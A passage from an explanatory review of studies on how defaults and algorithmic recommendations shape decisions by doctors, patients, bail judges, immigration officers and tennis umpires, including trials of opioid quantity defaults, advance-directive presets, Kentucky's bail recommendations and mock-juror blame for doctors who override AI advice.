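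The California trial can't show whether patients were better off with fewer tablets. George (2020) notes in *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change* that the researchers did not track undertreated pain or return visits.

In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) followed 21,331 patients after a new opioid prescription. They randomised 32 primary care sites and 4 emergency department sites in the Bronx, New York, to either a default of 10 tablets or their existing settings, which were usually 30 or blank. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose by 7.6 percentage points more at sites with the new default than at the other sites.

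Bachhuber and colleagues also estimate that the default reduced the average prescription by 2.1 tablets, but this figure depends heavily on their statistical adjustments. The unadjusted average fell from 32.2 to 25.3 tablets at sites with the new default and from 45.1 to 34.7 at the comparison sites, a slightly larger fall even in percentage terms. The shift towards small prescriptions is better supported than the fall in the average. Without the comparison sites, the researchers might have attributed a reduction of about seven tablets to the default, when most of it would probably have happened anyway.

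Over the next 30 days, patients at the two kinds of site were about equally likely to get another opioid prescription, visit an emergency department or go into hospital, and their total opioid dose did not differ significantly. These results are reassuring about the risk of prescribing too few tablets, with one exception. Among patients prescribed the more tightly controlled opioids, the default increased repeat prescriptions by 4.8 percentage points and emergency visits by 1.7 points, relative to its effect among patients on other opioids. This finding came from one of several exploratory analyses, so it may be due to chance, but it would also be expected if ten tablets were too few for the patients in most pain.

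### Advance directives for seriously ill patients

An advance directive is a document in which patients state what care they want if they become unable to decide. They may have to choose whether their care should put comfort or living longer first, without knowing how their illness will develop.

In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly assigned 132 patients with incurable lung and chest diseases to one of three versions of a real advance directive. One version had the comfort-oriented plan already marked, one had the life-extending plan marked, and one had nothing marked. Patients could cross out a preset choice and initial another. A larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), repeated the comparison at 20 clinics with 515 patients, most of whom had cancer.

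| Patients who chose comfort-oriented care | Comfort preset | Nothing preset | Life extension preset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 trial, completed forms | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| 2020 trial, completed forms | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |
| 2020 trial, all patients, with unreturned forms counted as not choosing comfort | 33.9% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

Chinese cancer patients responded similarly in *Structuring healthcare advance directives* (2023), where 32.6% chose comfort-oriented care when it was the default and 16.3% did when there was no default.

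The 2013 trial also helps test whether defaults work through implied advice or through the effort of changing them. The nurse and the consent form told patients that chance would decide which version they received, so they had little reason to read a preset choice as their doctor's advice. After patients returned the form, an investigator phoned them, explained the default, read back their choices and offered to change them. Of 95 patients, only two wanted to reconsider, and neither changed their choices about care. Changing an answer during the call took little effort, so neither explanation fits the result well.

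Halpern and colleagues suggest that many patients had no firm preference until they filled in the form. The phone call may also have come too late, since people tend to stand by a choice they have made. Any preset option always came first on the list, which may have contributed as well. Time pressure is an unlikely explanation, since patients could take the form away and had ten days before the nurse called to remind them.

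There was much less evidence that the defaults affected care. In the 2013 trial, patients in all three groups were highly satisfied with their planning. In the 2020 trial, which followed patients for a median of 18 months, patients given either preset form did not spend fewer days out of hospital than patients given the blank form. The groups also did not differ in quality of life, place of death, intensive care admissions or costs.

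Part of the reason may be that, among all the patients assigned a form, the share choosing comfort care differed by only 12 percentage points between the two presets. Even if those 12 patients in every 100 each spent 30 fewer days in hospital, the group average would change by less than four days. Patients spent a median of about 550 days out of hospital, with wide variation between them, so a trial of this size would probably miss such a change. Also, an advance directive affects care only if the patient becomes unable to decide and the doctors then use the form.

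### Consultations ordered by default

Palliative care aims to relieve symptoms and help seriously ill patients plan their treatment. In *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024) tested ordering these consultations by default at 11 US hospitals. Under usual care, patients saw palliative care specialists only if a clinician ordered a consultation. The hospitals switched at different times to a system in which the order went through unless a clinician cancelled it. The main analysis covered 24,065 patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure.

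With the default, 43.9% of patients had a consultation, compared with 16.6% without it, and consultations took place about a day earlier. Clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders, according to the National Institute on Aging, which funded the research. Cancellations therefore explain only a small share of the missed consultations. The trial did not require hospitals to add palliative care staff, which may explain some of the rest.

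Patients did not leave hospital any sooner, which was the trial's main outcome, and about as many died there with the default as without it. But with the default, the odds of leaving with a do-not-resuscitate order were 40% higher and the odds of going to a hospice were 30% higher, so the consultations seem to have changed later decisions about care. Length of stay is also a poor measure of pain or distress, which a consultation might relieve without sending anyone home earlier.

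Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, asked patients about their quality of life. They randomised 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee, with 562 patients whom an algorithm had identified as likely to benefit from palliative care. Clinicians at seven of the clinics received a message that a referral would go ahead unless they opted out within 48 hours and gave a reason. If they did not opt out, a nurse phoned the patient to offer a visit.

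Clinicians opted out for 31 of 296 patients. Of the other 265, 166 agreed to a visit and 130 had one within 12 weeks. Those 130 were 44% of the whole group, compared with 8% at the other clinics. The default applied only to the clinician. Patients still had to agree to a visit, and more than a third of the 265 did not. The nurse also arranged the appointment, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the default from that of practical help.

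Among patients who died within 24 weeks, 6 of 92 in the default group had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 14 of 87 in the other group. This suggests that the referrals reduced aggressive treatment near death, although the numbers are small and the result was only borderline significant. The groups did not differ in survival, quality of life or how well patients felt their clinicians understood them. However, only 78 patients completed a follow-up survey at 24 weeks, so the trial could easily have missed an improvement.

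### The average effect and publication bias

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants, mostly from outside medicine. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.53 to 0.83. If two options were equally popular, about 63% of people would choose an option when it was the default, compared with 37% when the other one was. The 2020 trial of advance directives found almost the same gap, 26 percentage points, among completed forms.

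The average effect does not reliably predict what a particular default will do. White and colleagues note that about 98% of the variation between the pooled results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, and that many studies found no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. The opioid trials show that the effect can be modest when doctors already have a usual quantity in mind.

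Publication bias may also have inflated the average, since published results exaggerate an effect if researchers mostly publish experiments that work. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes to how choices are presented that leave every option open. It found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, with larger effects for defaults and other changes to how options are structured, but it also found signs of publication bias. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier et al., 2022) replied that the average fell to 0.04 after correcting for this bias. The corrected evidence was inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes defaults.

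A correction for publication bias has to infer the missing studies from patterns in the published ones, such as small studies reporting unusually large effects. That pattern could partly reflect real differences, if researchers test stronger interventions in smaller studies. An average across calorie labels, reminder letters and retirement plans also has limited meaning, corrected or not. Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges may work even if the average effect is close to zero.

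The dispute matters less for the palliative care trials than for many other studies of defaults. Consultations rose from 16.6% to 43.9% among 24,065 patients. This result does not depend on a pooled average, and the researchers published it even though the main outcome had not changed. There is more reason to doubt smaller hospital studies. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (2023) reviewed 18 studies of 24 nudges, nine of them changes to defaults. The studies reported better care for 79% of the nudges, but only one study had a low risk of bias.

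### Requiring a choice

A designer who does not want to influence the answer can leave the box blank and require the operator to fill it in. This is called active choice. Everyone then has to spend time on the question, including those who would have been happy with a default.

*Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) compared opioid prescriptions at a Memphis emergency department before and after the hospital removed a preset of 20 tablets. The average fell from 18.2 to 15.4 tablets across 2,468 prescriptions. The data are from 2017 and 2018, when concern about opioids was already growing, and the study had no comparison hospital. The fall at the Bronx sites that kept their old settings is a reason to doubt that removing the preset caused all of the Memphis reduction.

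Other hospitals had mixed results. Lord and colleagues report that opioid prescribing also fell when a 20-tablet preset was removed in an earlier study, Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues' *By Default* (2018). But they cite two studies in which removing a preset had little effect, and suggest that this was partly because the preset was only 15 tablets. Delgado and colleagues describe one study in which removing a 15-tablet preset increased the quantity prescribed. In Philadelphia, doctors prescribed the same average quantity when they had to type a number as they did later with a preset of 10.

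Removing a default seems to help most when the preset is higher than doctors would choose for themselves. If they habitually prescribe too much, leaving the box blank doesn't change the habit. In Memphis, senior surgeons cut their prescriptions by about five tablets after the change, while surgical trainees hardly changed theirs. Lord and colleagues suspect that the old preset had already shaped the trainees' habits.

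None of these studies measured how long active choice takes. The Memphis hospital had introduced its preset to speed up prescribing. If typing a number takes five seconds, doing so for the 1,154 prescriptions written in the four months after the change would have taken the whole department about an hour and a half. Choosing takes much longer when the question is difficult, as with end-of-life care, and a patient might put the form aside. The 2020 trial found little sign that this happened. Patients returned 55% of the forms with no preset, compared with 51% of those with comfort preset and 55% of those with life extension preset.

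It is less clear how active choice would compare with the default orders for palliative care. Usual care at the 11 hospitals defaulted to no consultation, so the trial compared two defaults and did not show what clinicians would have chosen if the software had asked them. A trial at six University of Pennsylvania hospitals is testing a prompt for clinicians to provide palliative care themselves or call in specialists. The trial had stopped recruiting by April 2026, according to CenterWatch's *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge*, but has not yet reported results.

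Two larger trials compare default orders with other kinds of help. Tundra Space's *Improving the Delivery and Equity of Inpatient Palliative Care* describes one that began in August 2025, with a planned enrolment of 18,000 patients. Some clinicians will see only an alert about the patient's diagnosis and unmet needs, and others will see the same alert with a consultation already ordered. The difference between the groups should show how much the default adds to the effect of the information.

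The other trial began in February 2026 and will include about 78,000 patients at 48 hospitals, according to the PAIR Center, a University of Pennsylvania research centre for palliative care. It includes a default order and an alert that prompts clinicians to record the palliative care they have given or justify not giving it. Clinicians spend time on the default mainly when they want to cancel it, but the alert prompts them for a response whatever they decide. They already override many alerts, so some may respond to this one without thinking much about the patient. The trial is due to finish in 2030.

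## Bail judges before and after they were given recommendations

A Kentucky judge answers a phone call about someone police arrested a few hours earlier. The caller, a court employee known as a pretrial officer, gives the defendant's name and age, the charges and an account from the police report. Within a few minutes, the judge decides whether to set money bail.

Release without money bail is the risky action for the judge, because everyone can see the mistake if the defendant misses a court date or is arrested again. Money bail is the safe action. Some defendants pay it and go home, and others stay in jail because they can't pay, but people rarely find out when a detention was needless.

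### What changed in June 2011

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied what happened when Kentucky's legislature added recommendations to a risk score that judges already had. The score came from 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, an earlier case that was still pending added seven points, and a past misdemeanour conviction added two. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Officers told judges only the risk level.

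A new law took effect on June 8, 2011. It left the calculation alone but changed the phone calls in two ways.

| Risk level | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate | Officers could mention the level | Officers had to mention the level, and the law recommended no money bail |
| High | Officers could mention the level | Officers had to mention the level, with no recommendation |

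A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

The recommendation was much more lenient than judges had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had set no money bail in only 32% of cases. To match their existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release for scores below 4 instead of below 14.

If recommendations matter only because they carry information about risk, this one should have changed nothing, since judges already had the risk level. Albright's alternative explanation is that a recommendation reduces the judge's loss from some mistakes, because a judge who follows it and sees the defendant reoffend can blame the legislature. With the losses of 1 and 4 used earlier, halving the loss from a failed release to 2 raises the risk above which a judge detains from 20% to 33%. McLaughlin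 and Spiess's model, which penalizes deviating from a recommendation, reaches the same 33% by doubling the loss from needless detention instead, so bail decisions alone can't show which of the two losses changed.

### Two ways to measure the effect

Judges might have become more lenient in 2011 for other reasons, such as crowded jails. To allow for this, Albright first uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change among defendants who got the new recommendation with the change among high-risk defendants, who did not get it. If lenient decisions had risen by 17 percentage points in the first group and 2 points in the second, Albright would attribute the 15-point difference to the law.

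Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. That share rose by an estimated 15 percentage points, an increase of about 50%. The increase appeared at every risk score from 0 to 13.

This method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Their trends matched before the law, but Albright could check less than three months because Kentucky had changed the scoring formula in March 2011. The law, which ran to about 150 pages, also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences so that a change in which defendants came before judges would not be mistaken for a change in how judges decided. This left about 131,000 cases from the period up to June 2013.

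The second method, difference-in-discontinuities, uses only defendants close to the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but after the law only the person with 13 got a recommendation of no money bail. Judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the cut-off than just above.

The recommendation can't explain that whole gap. Judges also heard "moderate" on one side and "high" on the other, and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves the recommendation:

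- Gap after the law = recommendation + label + felony record = 12.7 points
- Gap before the law = label + felony record = 6.5 points
- Recommendation = 6.2 points

Judges were lenient in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

### Judges who had not used the scores

The law required officers to mention the risk level on every call. If some judges had never heard it before, they began receiving a prediction and a recommendation at the same time, and the estimates above combine the effects of both.

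Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk to estimate how often judges heard the risk label before the law. The recommendation is the same on both sides of that boundary, so only the label changes. After the law, judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to be lenient with defendants just below the boundary than with those just above it. Before the law, the gap was 7.9 points. If the label affects only judges who hear it, they must have heard it in about 80% of the earlier cases (7.9 divided by 9.9).

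For the other 20% of cases, the label was new at the moderate–high cut-off too. The label's effect there is at most 8.1 points, because 80% of that would account for the entire 6.5-point gap before the law. The new labels therefore explain at most 1.6 points (a fifth of 8.1), which leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation itself. This gives Albright's main result, that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for marginal cases. In an earlier draft, Albright (2024) put the increase at 50%.

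The range understates the uncertainty because it was calculated as if each estimate were exact. The 80% is also an inference from two gaps, since nobody recorded what officers said on the calls, and the gaps before the law are based on few cases. Both methods find that judges became more lenient, but for defendants with exactly 13 points, the difference-in-differences method gave an increase of 10.1 points and the second method gave 6.2.

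The label alone had a large effect, so a designer who removes the recommendation and keeps the labels still influences the decision.

### Defendants who were plainly low-risk

Albright's other check used people arrested for a misdemeanour who had a score of zero. They had no convictions, no pending cases and no missed court dates, and they made up 7% of the sample. A judge who hears those facts learns almost nothing more from the words "low risk". Even so, the share of lenient decisions in these cases rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

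This is the strongest evidence that recommendations affect decisions through more than the information they provide. Judges' decisions changed even though the law gave them no useful new prediction about these defendants, whether or not they had used the scores before.

The result doesn't establish that judges were worried about blame. A judge might follow the legislature's wishes out of duty. The law also meant that a judge who wanted money bail now had to give a reason, which makes the recommendation a little like a default. Some judges may also have set money bail out of habit until the recommendation made them reconsider. Before the law, a third of these defendants faced money bail despite having no record, and the risk of a new arrest seems too small to explain that.

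Albright calls the findings "consistent with" reduced liability, which is a fair description. In the current abstract, Albright writes more broadly that recommendations change the cost of certain decisions, which would also include the effort of giving a reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* provides some separate evidence that scrutiny matters. It found that judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants more often just before an election.

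Albright also cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who used arithmetic mistakes to study the effect of sentencing guidelines. When someone miscalculated the recommended sentence, the error affected the sentence the judge imposed. This shows that advice can change a decision even when the facts of the case don't support the advice, though a judge who hadn't noticed the mistake might have believed the number.

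### More lenient bail but little more release

When judges set no money bail for more defendants, the number of people released from jail can rise by less, because some of those defendants would have paid. If 15 more defendants in every 100 avoid money bail, but ten of them would have paid it and gone home anyway, only five more people leave jail. Kentucky judges could also reconsider bail for anyone who had not paid within 24 hours, which would make the increase in releases smaller still.

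Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that bail decisions changed substantially after the Kentucky law, but release increased only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. The Intercept (2020) puts the initial rise in release without money bail at 13 percentage points, close to Albright's estimate. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, concludes that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, although the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants. It also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

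Albright's data cover only the first two years, so the estimate doesn't show how long the effect lasted. The fading is also a small problem for the liability account, because the legislature's recommendation stayed in force and judges could have kept pointing to it. The fading is easier to explain if the effect came from a burst of attention to a new law, although judges may also have learned that the recommendation protected them less than they had hoped.

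*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider research and finds that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The 30% to 40% increase for marginal defendants in Kentucky is more consistent with this finding than it may seem, because it amounts to about five or six more lenient decisions in every 100.

Kentucky also tried taking the decision away from judges, through a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) found that total hours in detention fell by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, a rise that could be due to chance. The programme covered a narrower group of people than the 2011 recommendation, so the two effects are hard to compare. But an automatic rule prevents judges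 from returning to old habits, and also from catching cases where release is a bad idea.

### Taking away a recommendation to release

If recommending release makes officials more lenient, removing that recommendation should make them stricter. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains people facing deportation, used a risk assessment tool that could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release. The tool then referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often and recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

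Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after that date. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The tool now made many more recommendations to detain. Officers could still release people, but they overrode these recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the tool's advice.

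The sudden change makes it unlikely that a slow shift in policy caused the drop. But ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, and Hausman can't separate the effect of the new scores from the effect of the missing recommendation. Albright's study is stronger evidence about the effect of recommendations because the Kentucky scores stayed the same.

ICE officers were also working under a policy that favoured detention. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) accuses officers in the New York City area of manipulating the risk tool and routinely detaining low-risk immigrants. If officers already wanted to detain people, removing the release recommendation may have mattered partly because it confirmed what their superiors wanted. Hausman describes the change as a policy decision that ICE carried out through software.

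Hausman compares how often officials override advice in different settings.

| Who decides | Overrode advice to be lenient | Overrode advice to be strict |
|---|---|---|
| Judges in one study of criminal bail | 12% | More than half |
| Judges deciding on alternatives to incarceration | 57% | 27% |
| ICE officers before the change | Well over half | Almost never |

When the bail judges departed from the recommendations, they mostly did so to release more people, while the other judges and the ICE officers mostly did so to be stricter. Fear of blame for a failed release would not by itself explain why the bail judges were more lenient than advised. ICE officers have supervisors who can reverse their decisions, while judges have more independence, so the same tool might have quite different effects in the two settings.

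### Whether judges' overrides improve decisions

Judges have private information that a checklist lacks, but they may not use it well. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated that letting a predictive algorithm make bail decisions could cut jail populations by 42% with no change in crime. They compared the algorithm with judges working alone, so they didn't measure what happens when judges have the algorithm's advice and depart from some of it.

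Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges responded to the algorithm's recommendations but often overrode them, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants. An override can mean that a judge wants to release more or fewer people overall, or that the judge disagrees with the algorithm about which defendants are risky. To isolate disagreement about risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would make at the same release rate.

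If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, for example, the comparison is with releasing the 80 who have the lowest risk scores. The better decision maker is the one whose 80 include fewer people who miss court or are arrested again. At matched release rates, judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

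The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups of judges also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, but those who beat the algorithm were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The more accurate judges seem to differ from the less accurate ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said that mental health, substance abuse and financial resources mattered more to their decisions on money bail, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The more accurate judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address. They were also more likely to jail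 low-risk defendants after another defendant whose case they had handled was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

A rule against overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. A penalty for departing from advice would do the same, unless the more accurate judges were confident enough to override the advice and accept the penalty. Courts could try to teach the other judges what the best ones look for, but the survey can't show that this would work. Judges might learn to ask about mental health, for example, without learning how to interpret the answer.

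### Conduct that nobody sees

Angelova and colleagues had to estimate part of the comparison because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge kept in jail. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released.

The city assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among people below a certain risk score, misconduct is 10% for judges who release 70% of them, 11% for judges who release 80%, and 12% for judges who release 90%. Extending the line suggests that misconduct would be 13% if a judge released everyone. Angelova and colleagues did this kind of calculation at many scores.

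The estimate is most reliable where some judges already release almost everyone, because the line then extends only a short way past the data. Different ways of drawing the line gave similar results, as did a method that did not extend it past the most lenient judge and instead assumed a range of possible behaviour for the remaining defendants.

The results also depend on what counts as a mistake. The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues evaluated them by that standard. A judge might release someone who would lose a job or leave children without care if jailed, and instead jail someone with a slightly lower risk. That choice would count as an error if misconduct rose, even though some people would prefer it. The researchers found similar results when they weighted types of misconduct by their cost to society, but those weights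 don't account for jail harming some people more than others.

Because the comparison holds the release rate fixed, it can't show how many people judges should release. A judge can be poor at picking out risky defendants and still be right that the city jails too many people.

### The Dane County trial

For two and a half years, Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk assessment called the Public Safety Assessment by providing it at the first hearing for a randomly chosen half of eligible defendants (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The tool uses nine factors to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent crime. The court could release a defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail.

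The Associated Press (2019) described one of these hearings. The defendant had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over a fight with his fiancée. The court commissioner called the decision "a close call", said he would go along with the assessment, and ordered a signature bond. In the threshold model, a recommendation matters most in close cases like this one.

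*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, used preliminary data and found that the assessment had little overall effect on decisions. It also found suggestive evidence that the assessment made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky. If so, the small average effect combines changes in opposite directions.

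A randomised trial also avoids part of the missing-data problem. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and everyone given cash bail stays in jail.

| | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Jailed | 30 | 26 |
| Released, then misconduct | 14 | 15 |
| Jailed needlessly, if 20 in each group would misbehave when released | 24 | 21 |
| Jailed needlessly, if 30 in each group would misbehave when released | 14 | 11 |

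Nobody knows whether the true number who would misbehave is 20 or 30, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups. So in this example the assessment spares three people from needless detention whichever number is right. It also leads to one more failed release. Overall, that is an improvement if a failed release is twice as bad as a needless detention, but a loss if it is four times as bad.

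A later analysis of the trial by Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that decisions went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. It also found that providing recommendations did not make decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judge. The second comparison is harder because the algorithm never made the decisions in the trial, so it is unknown how some of the people it would have released would have behaved.

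This seems to contradict the finding that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it. The studies covered different places and tools, but they also tested different things. Angelova and colleagues matched the algorithm to each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County analysis tested the actual recommendations, including the cut-off for cash bail. The 2020 analysis had already suggested that these recommendations were too severe unless the county gave great weight to preventing missed court dates and new crimes. A tool could rank defendants better than most judges and still give poor advice because its cut-off is too strict. In that case, the county could keep the scores and recommend cash bail less often.

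## Who is blamed, and how that changes the risks people take

The Kentucky results fit the idea that judges worry about blame, but other motives could explain them. Researchers can learn more about blame from cases where the advice stays the same but mistakes become more visible or have worse consequences for the person who makes them.

### Judges before an election

In some US states, judges run for office as party candidates, and a crime by someone they released can become a campaign issue. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges facing competitive elections of this kind. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly after the election.

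The return to normal is consistent with a temporary rise in the consequences judges faced for a failed release. The judges' character or a gradual change in their opinion of the algorithm would not easily explain it. However, a judge who follows advice to detain is also being stricter, so it is unclear whether judges relied on the algorithm more or grew stricter with risky defendants and would have done so without it. Either way, the extra scrutiny pushed them towards detention, the safe choice.

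Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively. But a small change would be hard to detect. Suppose 10 of every 100 defendants are high-risk and judges detain two more of them before an election. If one of those two would have missed court or committed a crime, misconduct falls by only one case per 100 defendants. The result suggests that the public gained little from the extra detentions, but it doesn't prove that they were needless.

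### Tennis umpires under review

Line calls in tennis are much easier to score than bail decisions, since the ball lands either in or out.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) used tennis records from Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where each ball landed. Its maker reports an average error of 3.6 mm. From March 2006, players at some tournaments could challenge a call, and a large screen then showed the crowd whether the umpires had been right. Umpires still made the first call without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. Hawk-Eye had already recorded ball positions at seven tournaments before challenges began, so the researchers could compare 109 men's matches without review with 589 that had it.

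| Per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, umpires first called it "in" | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Ball was in, umpires first called it "out" | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| All mistaken first calls | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Mistakes left after any challenges | 13.9 | 9.0 |

The change was clearest on the closest balls. Umpires had mistakenly called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, and this share rose by 8.6 percentage points. Mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points as a share of balls that landed in by less than 20 mm. Both changes account for differences between matches, such as ball speed and the stage of the tournament.

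After similar adjustments, the overall rate of mistaken first calls fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Umpires evidently did not become careless because a machine would catch their mistakes, although they did make more mistakes on the closest serves.

A mistaken "out" call is more awkward to correct because it stops the rally. If the screen shows that the ball was in, the chair umpire must decide whether to award or replay the point, and one of the players may well object. If the screen shows that a ball called "in" during a rally was out, the point goes to the challenger. Umpires seem to have shifted towards mistaken "in" calls, which are less embarrassing to correct.

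Wanting fewer reversals does not fully explain the umpires' calls, because it would have given them a reason to call more balls out. Players' challenges overturned 34% of mistaken "in" calls and only 22% of mistaken "out" calls. The umpires seem to have cared more about how unpleasant a reversal was than about how often it happened.

Umpires also adjusted their calls within a match, calling more close balls in after the screen overturned an "out" call and fewer in after it overturned an "in" call. The change was about nine percentage points larger after an overturned "out" call.

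Almog and colleagues can't separate embarrassment from other motives, such as a wish to avoid arguments, or from umpires learning where they tended to go wrong. Tournaments were also not randomly assigned to have review. When they looked only at tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the main shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. However, a leading tennis official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

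The umpires' shift made the review system more useful, judging by the number of errors. If they had kept their old habits, challenges would have left about 10.2 mistakes per 100 close calls instead of 9.0. But that count treats mistaken "in" and "out" calls as equally bad. If a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the shift would make the system less useful. In a hospital or a court, where one type of error can be far worse than the other, a similar response to review could do serious harm even as the total number of errors fell.

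### Doctors who reject an AI's advice

Judges and umpires can predict fairly well what will happen to them after a mistake, but a doctor who considers overriding an AI system has to guess how a jury would react. The theory of recommendation-dependent preferences assumes that an error is worse for the decision maker when it goes against advice. Experiments with mock jurors test whether observers assign more blame for such errors.

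Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, told US adults about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to suggest drug doses. The system recommended the standard 900 mg every three weeks in some versions and a nonstandard 4,500 mg in others. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with a higher rating implying less liability. The researchers analysed responses from 1,356 people after excluding about a third of those who finished, nearly all for failing comprehension checks.

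In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while US juries hear from experts hired by each side.

| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
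|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Gave the non-standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose | Gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The German doctors' 6.07 appears in the paper as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

In 2020, people rated doctors who followed the AI's advice higher than doctors who gave the same dose against its advice. The non-standard dose earned a rating of 5.09 when the AI had recommended it and 3.87 when the AI had recommended against it, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was the same for the standard dose. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points whether or not the doctor had followed the advice. People seem to have judged doctors on both the dose and whether they followed the advice, and most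 said that both mattered.

When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, US adults in 2020 rated accepting it slightly more reasonable than refusing it. In 2023 there was no clear difference in any of the three groups. These results suggest that the law does not discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, although some legal scholars had expected it to because courts tend to favour standard care. A doctor who tries an unusual treatment therefore risks less blame if an AI recommended it than if the AI advised against it, and a doctor who refuses such a recommendation can't count on standard care for protection.

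The penalty for going against the advice was much smaller in the later US sample, at 0.42 points compared with 1.22 in the earlier one. People may have become less impressed by AI between 2020 and 2023. But the researchers also worded the question differently and excluded almost half of the US participants, so the two samples are not strictly comparable. Among German doctors the difference was about 0.5 points on average, and among German adults about 0.2.

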